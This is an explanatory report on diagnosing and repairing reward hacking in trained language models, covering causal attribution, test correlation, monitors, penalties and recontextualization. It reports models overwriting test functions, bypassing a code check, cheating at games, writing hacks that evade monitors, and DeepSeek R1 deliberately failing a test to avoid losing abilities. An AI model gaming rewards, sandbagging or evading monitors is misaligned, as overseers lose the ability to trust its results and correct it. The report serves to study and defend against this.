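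### Percentages that add up to 157

Even with an agreed baseline, the percentages of cases prevented by removing each cause can add up to more than 100. In Pearce and Greenland's example of 35 lung cancers among smokers exposed to asbestos, removing smoking would prevent 86 percent of the cases and removing asbestos would prevent 71 percent (the article prints 61, an arithmetic error), for a total of 157 percent.

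Each percentage is a correct prediction of what removing one cause would do, but the two should not be treated as shares of a whole. *Attributing diseases to multiple pathways* (Chen and Lee, 2018) discusses an alternative that gives joint causation its own share. Applied to the 35 cases, it attributes 26 percent to smoking alone, 11 percent to asbestos alone, 60 percent to the two together and 3 percent to neither. In the invented table, it would attribute 22.5 percent of the failures to the flawed reward alone, 10 percent to the bad tendency alone, 65 percent to both together and 2.5 percent to neither. This assumes that neither fault ever prevents a failure and that no failure has two sufficient causes. If those assumptions hold, "both together" is the most accurate short answer to what caused most of the failures.

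A court may have to decide how much of the damage one company should pay for. When an exposure and a second factor together cause a disease, Chen and Lee assign half the responsibility to the exposure, for lack of better information. But if the exposure also produced the second factor, they assign all the responsibility to the exposure. By the same rule, a flawed reward would be fully responsible for a failure if it created a disposition and then combined with it to cause that failure.

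The shares of lung cancer risk due to asbestos and to smoking overlap less in real data than in the textbook example. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* (2015) pooled the results of 17 studies. In the cohort studies, which follow people over time, asbestos alone multiplied the risk by 2.7, smoking alone by 6.4 and both together by 8.9. On those figures, removing smoking would lower the risk for someone with both exposures by 69 percent, and removing asbestos would lower it by 28 percent. These add up to 97 percent, so hardly anything is counted twice. The case-control studies, which compare patients with healthy people, imply about 80 and 35 percent, which add up to about 115 percent. The overlap can be large, as in the textbook example, but we can only find out by measuring it.

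Individual cases are harder. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a review of the biology, argues that the roles of the two exposures can't be separated in a patient who had both, and that the cancer was probably a single result of both acting together. Average risks can't confirm or refute this for a particular patient. Similarly, a four-cell table can't settle what caused a particular act of cheating.

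### Sharing out the interaction

The *Shapley value*, a popular way to divide a joint effect, comes from game theory. It treats the causes as players on a team and divides the team's winnings among them. Each player's share is the average amount that player adds, over every order in which the players could join (*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, 2026). Researchers mostly use the Shapley value to explain the predictions of machine learning models, but it can also divide causal effects. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD* (2026) uses it to divide an estimated effect on liver disease among five components of metabolic syndrome, such as waist size and blood pressure.

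With two faults there are only two orders. Start from the model with neither fault, which fails on 0.01 of tasks, and add the faults one at a time:

| Order | Added by the flawed reward | Added by the bad tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Reward first | 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Tendency first | 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 | 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Each fault's share is the effect it has alone plus half of the 0.26 interaction. The reward's share is 0.09 + 0.13 = 0.22, and the tendency's is 0.04 + 0.13 = 0.17. The shares add up to 0.39, the whole increase from 0.01 to 0.40.

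The even split is a convention. Nothing in the four failure rates shows that the reward is responsible for half of the joint failures. Giving both orders equal weight seems fair because it treats the causes alike, but fairness is not evidence about how a model came to fail.

The result also depends on how the investigator counts causes. Suppose the bad tendency consists of a habit from earlier training and a sentence in the prompt, and has no effect unless both are present. If the investigator counts these as separate causes, the reward is one of three causes instead of two, so it gets a third of the interaction instead of half. Its share drops from 0.22 to about 0.18, even though the reward, the model and the failure rates haven't changed.

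The calculation also assumes that an investigator can add or remove one fault without affecting the other. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, examine this problem using data on ten risk factors for stroke. They too average over the orders in which the factors could be removed, but they use a random sample because ten factors have more than 3.6 million possible orders. They point out that changing people's diets prevents some strokes directly and also lowers blood pressure, so a later blood pressure treatment prevents fewer strokes. Earlier calculations usually ignored that indirect effect. Because correcting the reward could similarly change the final disposition, an investigator should use the starting tendency as the second cause instead.

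### Why a share does not predict a repair

Repairing the reward lowers the failure rate by 0.35 in the model with both faults, but by only 0.09 if someone has already repaired the tendency. The reward's Shapley share, 0.22, is the average of these two effects. A developer who expects the repair to lower the failure rate by 0.22 would be right on average across a group of models in which exactly half have the bad tendency, but wrong about every model in that group.

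In the second of the two invented tables, either fault alone could produce most of the failures. The failure rate was 0.40 with both faults, 0.38 with only the flawed reward, 0.37 with only the bad tendency and 0.01 with neither.

| | Both faults needed for most failures | Either fault enough for most failures |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley share of the reward | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Shapley share of the tendency | 0.17 | 0.19 |
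| Reduction from repairing only the reward | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Reduction from repairing only the tendency | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Reduction from repairing both | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The shares are nearly the same in both columns, but repairing the reward alone almost eliminates the failure in one and barely affects it in the other. Averaging over the orders hides this difference, which is what a developer most needs to know.

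*Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* (2026) found a more extreme case in a simulation of people trying to get an automated decision corrected. They face 11 barriers, such as not knowing their legal rights, and any one of them can stop an attempt. Removing one barrier would do almost nothing, because the other ten would still be there. The Shapley shares were fairly even, with none above about 11 percent, but they don't show how much removing a single barrier would help. The barriers fall into three layers, and in one version of the simulation, removing the best single layer raised the success rate to only 4.5 percent, while removing all three raised it to 96.8 percent. The paper describes its Shapley values as an allocation under the model's assumptions and "not as a causal claim", and any report of Shapley values for an AI failure should include the same caveat.

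### When one cause is a good enough answer

Sometimes it is reasonable to name a single cause. Suppose the failure rates were 0.40 with both faults, 0.37 with only the flawed reward, 0.04 with only the bad tendency and 0.01 with neither. The flawed reward adds 0.36 and the bad tendency adds 0.03, whether or not the other fault is present, so the interaction is zero. The Shapley shares are also 0.36 and 0.03, so contribution and difference agree, as they do for the particle. Saying that the reward caused the failure would mislead nobody here.

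It makes sense to name a main cause if the interaction is too small to change which cause matters more, even if it isn't exactly zero. An investigator can check this by comparing the smallest effect of the supposed main cause with the largest effect of the other one. In the first invented table, the reward's effect ranges from 0.09 to 0.35 and the tendency's from 0.04 to 0.30. These ranges overlap, so the ranking depends on which effects are compared.

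The pooled cohort studies on lung cancer pass this test. Smoking adds between 5.4 and 6.2 times the baseline risk, depending on whether the person has also worked with asbestos, and asbestos adds between 1.7 and 2.5 times. These ranges don't overlap, so smoking is the bigger cause for people with exposures like those in the studies, although asbestos is still a cause. The ranges in the textbook example do overlap, so calling one cause bigger in that case would need more explanation.

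The average scores in *Shallow Beliefs*, excluding the blackmail scenario, fail the test because they give no reason to name one factor over the other. Measured from the original model before reinforcement learning, hacking training and the documents each added 0.033 alone and 0.134 when the other was present.

A sound claim about the cause must also state its baseline and the range of cases it covers. In *Steering RL Training*, training with the loophole closed produced almost no cheating, so the open loophole, compared with a closed one, caused nearly all of the model's cheating. This doesn't show that the model's starting tendencies were irrelevant, because the comparison used the same starting model throughout. A model with different tendencies might never have found the loophole.

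## How should conflicting test results be weighed?

To say that a flawed reward caused a failure, an investigator has to know what would have happened with a different reward or a different starting tendency, and tests give imperfect evidence of this. *Bayesian updating* is the standard way to combine imperfect results. The investigator assigns a prior probability to each possible explanation. After each test result, they multiply each explanation's current probability by how likely the result would be if that explanation were true, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

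With only two explanations, the calculation is short:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a test result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Suppose an investigator considers the reward and the disposition equally likely to be at fault, and has a retraining test that is right 90 percent of the time. If the failure disappears under a repaired reward, that result has a probability of 0.9 if the reward was at fault and 0.1 if it wasn't, so the likelihood ratio is 9. The odds that the reward was at fault rise from 1:1 to 9:1, which is a probability of 90 percent.

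### Four explanations and two repairs

The investigator now keeps the original reward, repairs the starting tendency and trains again. The failure disappears again, which suggests that this tendency caused it. The two results contradict each other only if the failure had a single cause. The table adds the two joint explanations and gives the chance of each pattern of results, assuming each test is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent. All the numbers are invented.

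| Explanation | Should repairing the reward remove the failure? | Should repairing the tendency remove it? | Chance that each repair removes it | Chance that neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Disposition alone | No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Both needed | Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Either enough | No | No | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

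If the four explanations start with equal priors, the last two columns are also the updated probabilities, because each column adds up to 1. The probability of "both needed" rises from 25 to 81 percent when each repair removes the failure, as does that of "either enough" when neither repair does.

An investigator who had considered only "reward alone" and "disposition alone" would multiply the probability of each by 0.09 and end up at even odds again, so the two expensive experiments would seem to have been uninformative. But the investigator should have treated a value as low as 0.09 as a warning, because each explanation gave a probability of 0.81 to another pattern of results, which did not occur.

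Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, study the same problem in automated science. If every theory on a program's list omits the same mechanism, the theories may agree with one another and all be wrong, and an experiment chosen only to tell them apart may never expose the omission. Their program chooses a change to the list together with an experiment to test whether the change is necessary. On 400 simulated systems, it recovered the true mechanism 89.5 percent of the time, compared with 79.5 percent for a version that chose changes and experiments separately.

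The program revises its list of explanations only when a rival explanation predicts the results much better than any on the list. In the invented example, the results were 9 times as likely (0.81 / 0.09) under "both needed" as under either single cause. To keep the overall risk of wrongly rejecting an adequate list at 5 percent, the rule that Ma and colleagues use requires a factor of 40 for the first revision. One pair of results would therefore not be enough, but a second independent pair with the same outcome would raise the factor to 81, which is above the threshold.

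The priors matter too. If the investigator had started with 45 percent on each single cause and 5 percent on each joint one, the same two results would have left "reward alone", "disposition alone" and "both needed" at 33 percent each. Equal priors are hard to justify exactly, but a prior of zero on joint causes is worse, because no amount of evidence can raise it.

### Tests that make the same mistake

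The multiplication in the table is valid only if the tests err independently. Suppose the investigator stops both retraining runs early, and the model with the repaired tendency would have started to hack later on. The reward alone was at fault, but both repairs seem to have worked. Let the chance that the second test wrongly implicates the disposition in this way rise from 0.1 to 0.5. The weight of "reward alone" becomes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the total becomes 1.36:

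0.81 / (0.45 + 0.09 + 0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.60

The probability of "both needed" falls from 81 to about 60 percent, and that of "reward alone" rises to 33 percent. Stopping early could just as easily make the reward repair look effective when the disposition alone caused the failure. If the probability of that error is also 0.5, "both needed" falls to 47 percent.

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call it a strong assumption that two tests are independent once the patient's true condition is known. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* considers it tenable only when the tests rest on different biology, such as a visible examination of tissue and a genetic test. Otherwise, it adds a covariance term to the product of the two probabilities:

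P(both positive | disease) = P(first positive | disease) · P(second positive | disease) + covariance

In the invented example, the probability of "both needed" falls to 60 percent mainly because stopping early has made the second test much less accurate, and only partly because the tests are correlated. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives an upper limit for the covariance. If each test were still right 90 percent of the time, the covariance under "reward alone" could be at most 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01, and "both needed" would still have a probability of about 80 percent.

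Correlation between two tests does more harm when they agree on the cause. Two independent tests that are each right 90 percent of the time have a joint likelihood ratio of 0.81 / 0.01 = 81. With a covariance halfway to its limit, the ratio is 0.855 / 0.055, or about 16. At the limit, it is 9, the same as for one test alone. *Honey authenticity*, on reporting laboratory findings about suspect honey, recommends counting only one result, as a precaution, when results are probably strongly correlated.

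Two monitors that read the same chain of thought are likely to be positively dependent. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that the second of two such tests is less sensitive among the cases the first one missed than it is overall. A second monitor would therefore be least useful on hacks that leave no trace in the reasoning, which is where the investigator needs it.

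*Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that repeating even a weak test many times eventually gives an accurate diagnosis, as long as the repetitions are independent. Retraining five times with different random seeds averages out random variation between runs. But if all five runs use the same faulty repair, they will probably give the same wrong answer.

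Epidemiologists deal with this by *triangulation*, which means comparing results from methods whose main sources of bias are unrelated. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, ask researchers to state the direction of each bias and, ideally, to include methods whose biases point in opposite directions. For a trained model, an incomplete reward repair makes the disposition look like the cause, while onward retraining makes the reward look like the cause because it can suppress a habit of any origin. If both tests point to the reward, these biases can't explain the agreement. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends selecting such methods in advance rather than gathering whatever results already exist.

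A simple vote is a poor way to weigh conflicting results. If an investigator blames the reward when *either* of two independent, 90 percent accurate tests implicates it, they will catch 99 percent of flawed rewards but also blame 19 percent of sound ones. Requiring *both* tests to implicate it reduces these figures to 81 and 1 percent. Such rules suit two tests for the same disease, but repairing the reward and repairing the tendency test different things, and a vote discards the pattern of results that identifies a joint cause.

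### What published protocols cover

*Model Incrimination* comes closest to a protocol for finding out why a model misbehaved. Investigators first read the model's reasoning to form hypotheses, then test them by changing the environment. Because nobody knows the true cause, they judge a hypothesis by whether independent experiments agree. But the protocol is meant to distinguish deliberate misbehaviour from confusion, not to determine whether training rewarded the behaviour.

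*M-CARE* (2026) proposes a standard case report for behavioural failures, modelled on medical case reports. It separates faults in the model from those caused by its prompt, since two models that fail in the same way may need different fixes. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety and found no general safety evaluation that developers apply consistently across the leading models.

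There is no established standard for weighing a flawed reward against a misgeneralized disposition. The order of steps below is an inference from experiments on trained models and from the medical literature, and nobody has tested it as a procedure. The checks that take the least work come first because each can remove the conflict.

### Before blaming anything

Lawlor and colleagues require all the methods to address the same causal question and researchers to account for differences in the length and timing of exposure. For a trained model, this means using the same tasks, prompts and measure of failure in every test, and comparing models after similar amounts of training. If one test covers goblins in Nerdy conversations and another covers goblins in ordinary ones, the results can differ and both be right.

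**Results can vary between training runs with the same settings.** *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a small Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, produced harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted habit of answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After three runs with identical settings, the models gave that answer 100, 40 and 70 percent of the time.

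The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model and found that differences between seeds were larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe. It estimated that detecting an effect of 6.3 percentage points would take about 11 seeds per condition, and that detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40. If a laboratory's runs varied as much, a drop of 35 points would be obvious after a few runs, but the laboratory would need at least 40 per cell to detect the 3-point drop from repairing the reward in the invented case where either fault was enough to cause the failure.

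The same study shows why a laboratory should measure the noise in the particular failure it is investigating. Across three seeds, the language of the model's reasoning did not vary, but the share of questions it never answered in the requested form ranged from 3 to 41 percent.

**Clean repairs.** A repair may be incomplete, or it may change something else as well. Aditya and Gerson's *Why did my model do that* gives an example of each from experiments that changed a model's prompt or environment. In one, DeepSeek R1 deliberately failed a mathematics test 60.5 percent of the time after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove its abilities. The researchers suspected that it had taken this as an instruction to do badly. When they added a sentence saying they wanted to measure its maximum ability, it still failed deliberately 34.9 percent of the time, so confusion seemed to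 explain less than half of the behaviour. But the model had often noticed the sentence and reasoned around it. Clearer changes to the documents reduced the rate to 4.2 percent.

In another experiment, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated at guessing a secret number. Presenting the task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment reduced cheating from 76.8 to 56.5 percent. But the casual version also made the model more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The serious framing may therefore have increased cheating by more than the measured 20 points.

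When repairs may be incomplete, a failed repair is weaker evidence than a successful one, because two incomplete repairs can leave the failure in place just as two redundant causes would. Suppose a repair that should remove the failure does so only 60 percent of the time, and one that should have no effect appears to work 10 percent of the time. If each repair removes the failure, "both needed" has a probability of 73 percent, not much below the original 81. If neither does, the weights are 0.36 for each single cause, 0.16 for "both needed" and 0.81 for "either enough", which now has a probability of only 48 percent.

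*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the same research as *Model Incrimination*, likewise advises updating very little on a failed prediction unless there is strong reason to think the experiment would have detected the effect. Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed a required code check in 13 percent of attempts. If it knew that its developers would disapprove, it might have chosen a narrow review that would miss the workaround. It never chose such a review more often than in honest runs. The researchers treated this result as weak evidence of innocence, because the model might have recognized the test or found it confusing.

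### Listing the explanations and filling the missing cell

After these checks, the investigator can list the explanations, including the joint ones and "something else". The program of Ma and colleagues flagged its list as inadequate in 88 percent of cases where it could not propose the true mechanism, and wrongly endorsed a theory in 5.5 percent. *EvoSCM* (2026), another system for automated science, requires a prediction from each hypothesis before the experiment, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit the result.

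The investigator then needs all four cells of the table. Aditya and Gerson found an example of what an investigator can miss without them. While improving a funding email for a surveillance company in Myanmar, Kimi K2.5 warned the investors in 65 percent of runs. Moving the company to Sweden reduced this only to 59 percent, so the country seemed to matter little. When the researchers removed several stronger reasons for concern, including the ethical and legal ones, the rate was 19 percent for Myanmar and 3 percent for Sweden.

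| | Other reasons present | Other reasons removed |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 65 | 19 |
| Sweden | 59 | 3 |

The interaction is 65 − 59 − 19 + 3 = −10 percentage points. A negative interaction is expected when one cause partly hides another. These factors were in the prompt rather than in training, but the arithmetic is the same.

In *Countdown-Code*, some models trained under an exploitable reward didn't learn to hack it unless their earlier training had included a small share of bad demonstrations. This shows that the demonstrations mattered. To find out whether the flawed reward was also necessary, an investigator has to compare the models that hacked with models that saw the same demonstrations but then trained under a sound reward.

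### Choosing the next experiment

EvoSCM picks the experiment for which the competing hypotheses make the most different predictions. *From Answers to Policies* (2026) adds the cost. The value of a test q is:

V(q) = I(F; O | E) − λ · C(q)

Here, I is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the list of mechanisms F from seeing the outcome O, given the existing evidence E. C is the cost of the test, and λ sets how much information the test should provide per unit of cost.

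Four equally likely explanations have 2 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In the invented example, repairing the reward is expected to provide about 0.53 bits of information at the start. After both repairs have removed the failure, repeating the reward repair is expected to provide only about 0.21 bits, even if its errors are independent. The same money is usually better spent on a different kind of test.

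The choices in this table follow from the likeliest remaining mistake in each case. They are judgements, not experimental findings.

| After repairing only the reward | After repairing only the tendency | Leading explanation | Most informative next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure disappears | Failure remains | Reward alone | Train a very different starting model under the flawed reward. If it doesn't fail, the reward probably depends on a tendency that the repair missed |
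| Failure remains | Failure disappears | Disposition alone | Score the remaining failure under the repaired reward. If it scores well, the reward repair was faulty |
| Failure disappears | Failure disappears | Both needed | Describe the exploit neutrally to the model with the repaired tendency, and train it for longer under the flawed reward. If it now fails, the tendency repair may only have delayed the discovery |
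| Failure remains | Failure remains | Either enough | Make both repairs at once. If the failure still remains, the repairs were faulty or there is another cause |
| Failure becomes rarer | Failure becomes rarer | Unclear | Run all four cells several times and calculate the interaction |

When neither repair works alone, making both at once is especially useful if the main worry is a faulty repair. If the reward alone caused the failure and its repair was faulty, adding a tendency repair will not help. If either cause was enough and both repairs are good, the failure should disappear. With the original 90 percent tests, its disappearance would raise the probability of "either enough" from 81 to about 97 percent. But if chance differences between runs made the earlier results wrong, the double repair should work under all four explanations and so would not distinguish between them. The investigator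 would then do better to repeat the single repairs.

*From Answers to Policies* also points out that a result can narrow the list of possible causes without changing which repair is justified. Before starting another run, an investigator should therefore write down which outcomes would change the decision, and can postpone the run if none would.

### When retraining costs too much

A lab that can't afford to retrain its largest model can start with smaller ones. Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model would start to hack under eight unseen recipes. The median prediction was off by 11.3 percent, less than half the error from running each target recipe five times. The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 against 0.67.

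The simulation can help estimate the effect of a starting tendency because it begins from samples of the target model's behaviour before training. It is less useful for testing a reward repair. The simulator learns how rewards reinforce behaviour from its reference runs, so an investigator would probably need new runs under the repaired reward. It also predicts only the kinds of hacking that appear in its reference runs.

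*Training-data attribution* could save more work. It uses gradients to estimate which training episodes taught a behaviour, without removing them and retraining. Nautiyal tested it on the planted "QZXBT" habit, which came from a bonus for some early responses containing the word. Several methods picked out those responses at more than four times the rate of chance. But ranking the training steps by gradient size, with no information about the habit, did about as well, so the methods had found steps in which the model learned something rather than identifying the responses that taught it the habit.

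Scoring responses one by one gave unstable results. On one trained model, the separation between responses with and without the habit measured 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. On new responses from the same model, it measured 0.53, too close to chance to count.

In a closely matched earlier setup, Nautiyal retrained without the rewarded responses, which lowered the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other responses at random had no effect. Attribution may help identify which episodes to remove, but testing whether they caused the habit still requires removing them and retraining.

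*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes a more basic problem than noisy gradients. Removing one example from ordinary fine-tuning leaves the others unchanged, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own later training data, so removing an early episode changes what the model tries next. A log of the original run may not contain enough information to work out what would have happened without that episode.

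If even small retraining runs are impossible, the investigator can still change prompts and steer internal features in the finished model, but several training histories may fit the results equally well. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting all reward functions compatible with a model's behaviour instead of picking one. The same practice suits a diagnosis of joint causes. In the example with the shared error, no single explanation has a probability above 60 percent, but "reward alone" and "both needed" together have 93 percent. The investigator can therefore be fairly confident that the failure would not have occurred without the flawed reward, but can't tell whether it also needed a bad starting tendency.

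## What should be repaired when both causes are at work?

A developer can sometimes choose a repair before the diagnosis is complete. If "reward alone" and "both needed" are the only likely explanations, repairing the reward should remove the failure either way. The choice is harder when the likely explanations require different repairs, or when the best repair for the current model is a poor one for later training.

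### Matching the repair to the structure

When a failure needs both a flawed reward and a bad starting tendency, fixing either one will stop it at least until the next round of training, so the developer can choose the easier repair. For the coding assistant that quits before the tests run, the options are to make the grader reject unfinished runs or to start from a model that isn't inclined to look for ways around checks.

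When either cause is enough to produce the failure on its own, the developer has to repair both. In the invented table for this case, making only one repair would gain almost nothing.

In a chain, the developer should repair the reward first, because otherwise further training will keep re-creating the disposition. But a sound reward doesn't undo what the model has already learned. The cleanest solution is to return to a copy saved before the rewarded stage and repeat that stage with the repaired reward. If that costs too much, the developer has to train the disposition away in the situations it has spread to, then test for it using cues from the original training, since *Conditional misalignment* found that common interventions can leave misbehaviour that appears only when such cues are present. The model's old outputs also need to stay out of later training data, because training on them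 may pass the habit on, as OpenAI's goblin case suggests.

In a loop, which cause to repair depends on timing. While a model uses an exploit in 1 attempt out of 50, removing either the reward for it or the inclination to try it can stop it from becoming more frequent. Once nearly every attempt uses the exploit, it is too late to help that model by cleaning up its earlier training, and the developer faces the same problem as at the end of a chain.

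### When the smaller cause is the better repair

In the first invented table, repairing only the reward lowers the failure rate from 40 to 5 percent, and repairing only the tendency lowers it to 10 percent. The reward also had the larger Shapley share. By every measure so far, the developer should repair the reward.

But the developer will probably train the model again. Let p be the probability that later training contains a new flaw of the same kind. A developer who repaired only the reward still has a model with the bad tendency, so a new flaw would bring the failure rate back to 0.40. The expected rate is:

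(1 − p) · 0.05 + p · 0.40 = 0.05 + 0.35p

If the developer repairs only the tendency, the figure stays at 0.10, because it already assumes a flawed reward. Repairing only the reward is therefore the worse choice when 0.35p exceeds 0.05, or when p is above one in seven (about 14 percent), even if the flawed reward has the larger share of the blame.

If each new training environment has an independent 1 percent chance of containing such a flaw, just 16 environments have about a 15 percent chance of containing at least one, which is slightly more than one in seven. However, a single flawed environment among many might do less damage than the table assumes, which would raise the break-even point.

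The calculation also assumes that the tendency repair lasts. If later training undoes it with probability q, the expected rate after that repair is 0.10 + 0.30q, and the break-even point becomes:

p = 1/7 + 6q/7

With q at one half, p would have to exceed 57 percent before the tendency repair was the better choice.

There are no good estimates of either probability. For p, the results from Baldo and colleagues are discouraging, because their counsellor found mostly new exploits after they retrained its reward model. A loophole in a test script is much easier to close permanently. For q, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence on documents that developers use to shape a model's values before its final training. In some studies the effects lasted through reinforcement learning, but in another they tended to disappear once the model learned to reason at length.

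### Penalizing or discarding detected hacks

If a developer can't find or close a loophole, the next best option may be to catch the model using it. *Steering RL Training* (December 2025) compared ways of doing this in the environment where Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite the function that tested its programs. The researchers kept the loophole open and used a monitor to flag hacks, then either subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer or discarded the flagged answers. They ran each condition three times.

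With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking near zero, and discarding was almost as good. Both methods produced models that programmed better than those trained with the loophole closed. The researchers could not explain this, but they suggest that the model may try to tamper with tests even where tampering doesn't work, or that hacking goes along with poor reasoning.

Real monitors make mistakes. An activation probe trained to recognize hacks was right about 80 percent of the time during training. None of its three penalty runs learned to hack, but one of its three discarding runs did. A language model acting as judge caught most hacks but was right only about half the time. With this judge, the penalty still gave some protection, but two of the three discarding runs learned to hack, and the model being trained learned noticeably less about coding under both methods. Inoculation prompting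 gave modest protection that varied greatly between runs.

A penalty changes the reward, so it is a partial reward repair. Whether it is large enough depends on how many hacks slip through. In this environment a correct program earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned 0.5. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that catches 90 percent of hacks, a hack earns on average:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

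An honest program that fails the tests gets a reward of only 0.5, so hacking still earns more on average when the model can't solve a problem. In one run with a simulated monitor of this accuracy, the model did learn to hack. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for hacking to −0.10, but it would also have taken more reward from the model each time the monitor mistakenly flagged an honest program.

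Discarding leaves the reward function alone and changes which answers the model learns from. At equal monitor accuracy, it reduced coding performance by about 2 percentage points less than penalties did. But four discarding runs ended with hacking rates above 20 percent, compared with one penalty run. One reason is that when the monitor discards too many answers, few remain in each batch, so the hacks it misses have a large effect.

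### Why the probe did worse a year later

In November 2026, Wong and colleagues returned to the coding environment with ten runs per condition and twice as many training steps. This time simple penalties from a probe or a judge mostly failed. The model still learned to hack in most runs, and it ended up worse at programming than one trained without the loophole.

This result is more reliable because it comes from more runs, but the two experiments also used different probes. The earlier probe was trained on examples of hacks in the same kind of environment, while the later one was trained on other data. When Wong and colleagues trained another probe on hacks from their own environment, it suppressed hacking again. The earlier success therefore seems to have depended on having examples of the exploit, and a developer who has those can often just close the loophole. The models also learned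 to write hacks that the monitors missed, so simulated monitors with random errors often did better than real ones of similar accuracy.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found similarly incomplete protection in two other small models. Without a remedy, the models hacked in 99.9 and 78.9 percent of attempts. A judge's penalty reduced this to about 32 and 24 percent. Using an internal signal of shortcut-taking to adjust how strongly the model learned from each answer worked better.

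Wong and colleagues also reduced hacking without a monitor by making the training problems easier. When they replaced some problems so that the model could solve 49 percent at the start instead of 20 percent, the share of runs in which it learned to hack fell from 100 to 60 percent. This repair changes neither the reward function nor the starting model. It works because the model gains less from hacking when its honest attempts often succeed. Without a penalty, a model that solves a share s of the problems gains an average of 3 · (1 − s) points by hacking rather than trying honestly, or 2.4 points on the original set and about 1.5 on the easier one.

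A penalty can remove the advantage of hacking altogether. Suppose the monitor also wrongly flags 10 percent of honest answers, lowering their average reward by 0.3 points. An honest attempt then earns 0.2 + 3s, and a hack still earns 0.8. Honesty therefore earns more once s, the share of problems the model can solve, exceeds a fifth. Training may still not favour honesty, because the model has to try both approaches before the difference in reward can affect its behaviour.

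The team combined easier problems with better monitors in two other environments. In the first, patients suggested a diagnosis, and the model got partial credit for agreeing when they were wrong. The improved probe and judge each cut this behavior by more than 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without that credit, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the second, the model wrote short biographies and was rewarded partly for the number of facts, so it learned to invent them. The improved judge eliminated the invention, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9 percentage points. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed hacking without reducing performance somewhat, and that monitoring is not a substitute for careful environment design.

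### Cleaning up what the model brings to training

*Countdown-Code* tested a repair that leaves the reward flawed. Its arithmetic models had picked up a tendency to hack from a few bad demonstrations earlier in training. When the researchers filtered out those demonstrations, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model's score for honest solutions rose to about 0.78. Penalties during reinforcement learning also preserved the model's ability to solve puzzles. Inoculation prompting reduced that ability early in training, and it recovered only partly.

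Filtering is attractive because a developer needs to do it only once. But it worked here because the tendency came largely from those demonstrations. Before training in the LeetCode environment, Qwen3-4B had hardly any such tendency for filtering to remove, and it still found the loophole in every run. Filtering also doesn't fix the reward, so a model that discovers the exploit later can still learn it.

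Removing bad examples has been more dependable than trying to add a good disposition in advance, for example through the documents in *Shallow Beliefs* or the character training of gpt-oss-20b.

### Recontextualization

*Recontextualization* changes the prompt between the moment when the model writes an answer and the moment when it learns from it. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, describe it as inoculation prompting that applies only while the model is updating. It has three steps:

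1. The model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, such as an instruction not to special-case the tests.
2. The flawed reward scores the answers as usual.
3. The developer substitutes a more permissive prompt, such as one that allows special cases, and trains the model on the answers as if it had written them under that prompt.

Having the model write its answers under the discouraging prompt should make hacks rarer. If a hack still appears and earns reward, training under the permissive prompt teaches the model to hack when it has permission, which ordinary users don't give. Honest answers teach it to behave well even when it has permission not to. Ordinary inoculation prompting doesn't make hacks rarer in the answers, because the model writes them under the permissive prompt too.

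*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* used the reverse swap, which made GPT-4o-mini hack more, so it is only indirect evidence that this swap helps. Azarbal and colleagues made the direct case later in 2025, in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*.

As that title suggests, the method leaves the reward unchanged. It changes the training prompt, which is part of what the model starts the rewarded stage with. It needs no monitor, which is an advantage when nobody knows what the hacks look like. Performance is likely to drop because the prompts differ, so the model learns from answers it might not have written under the permissive one.

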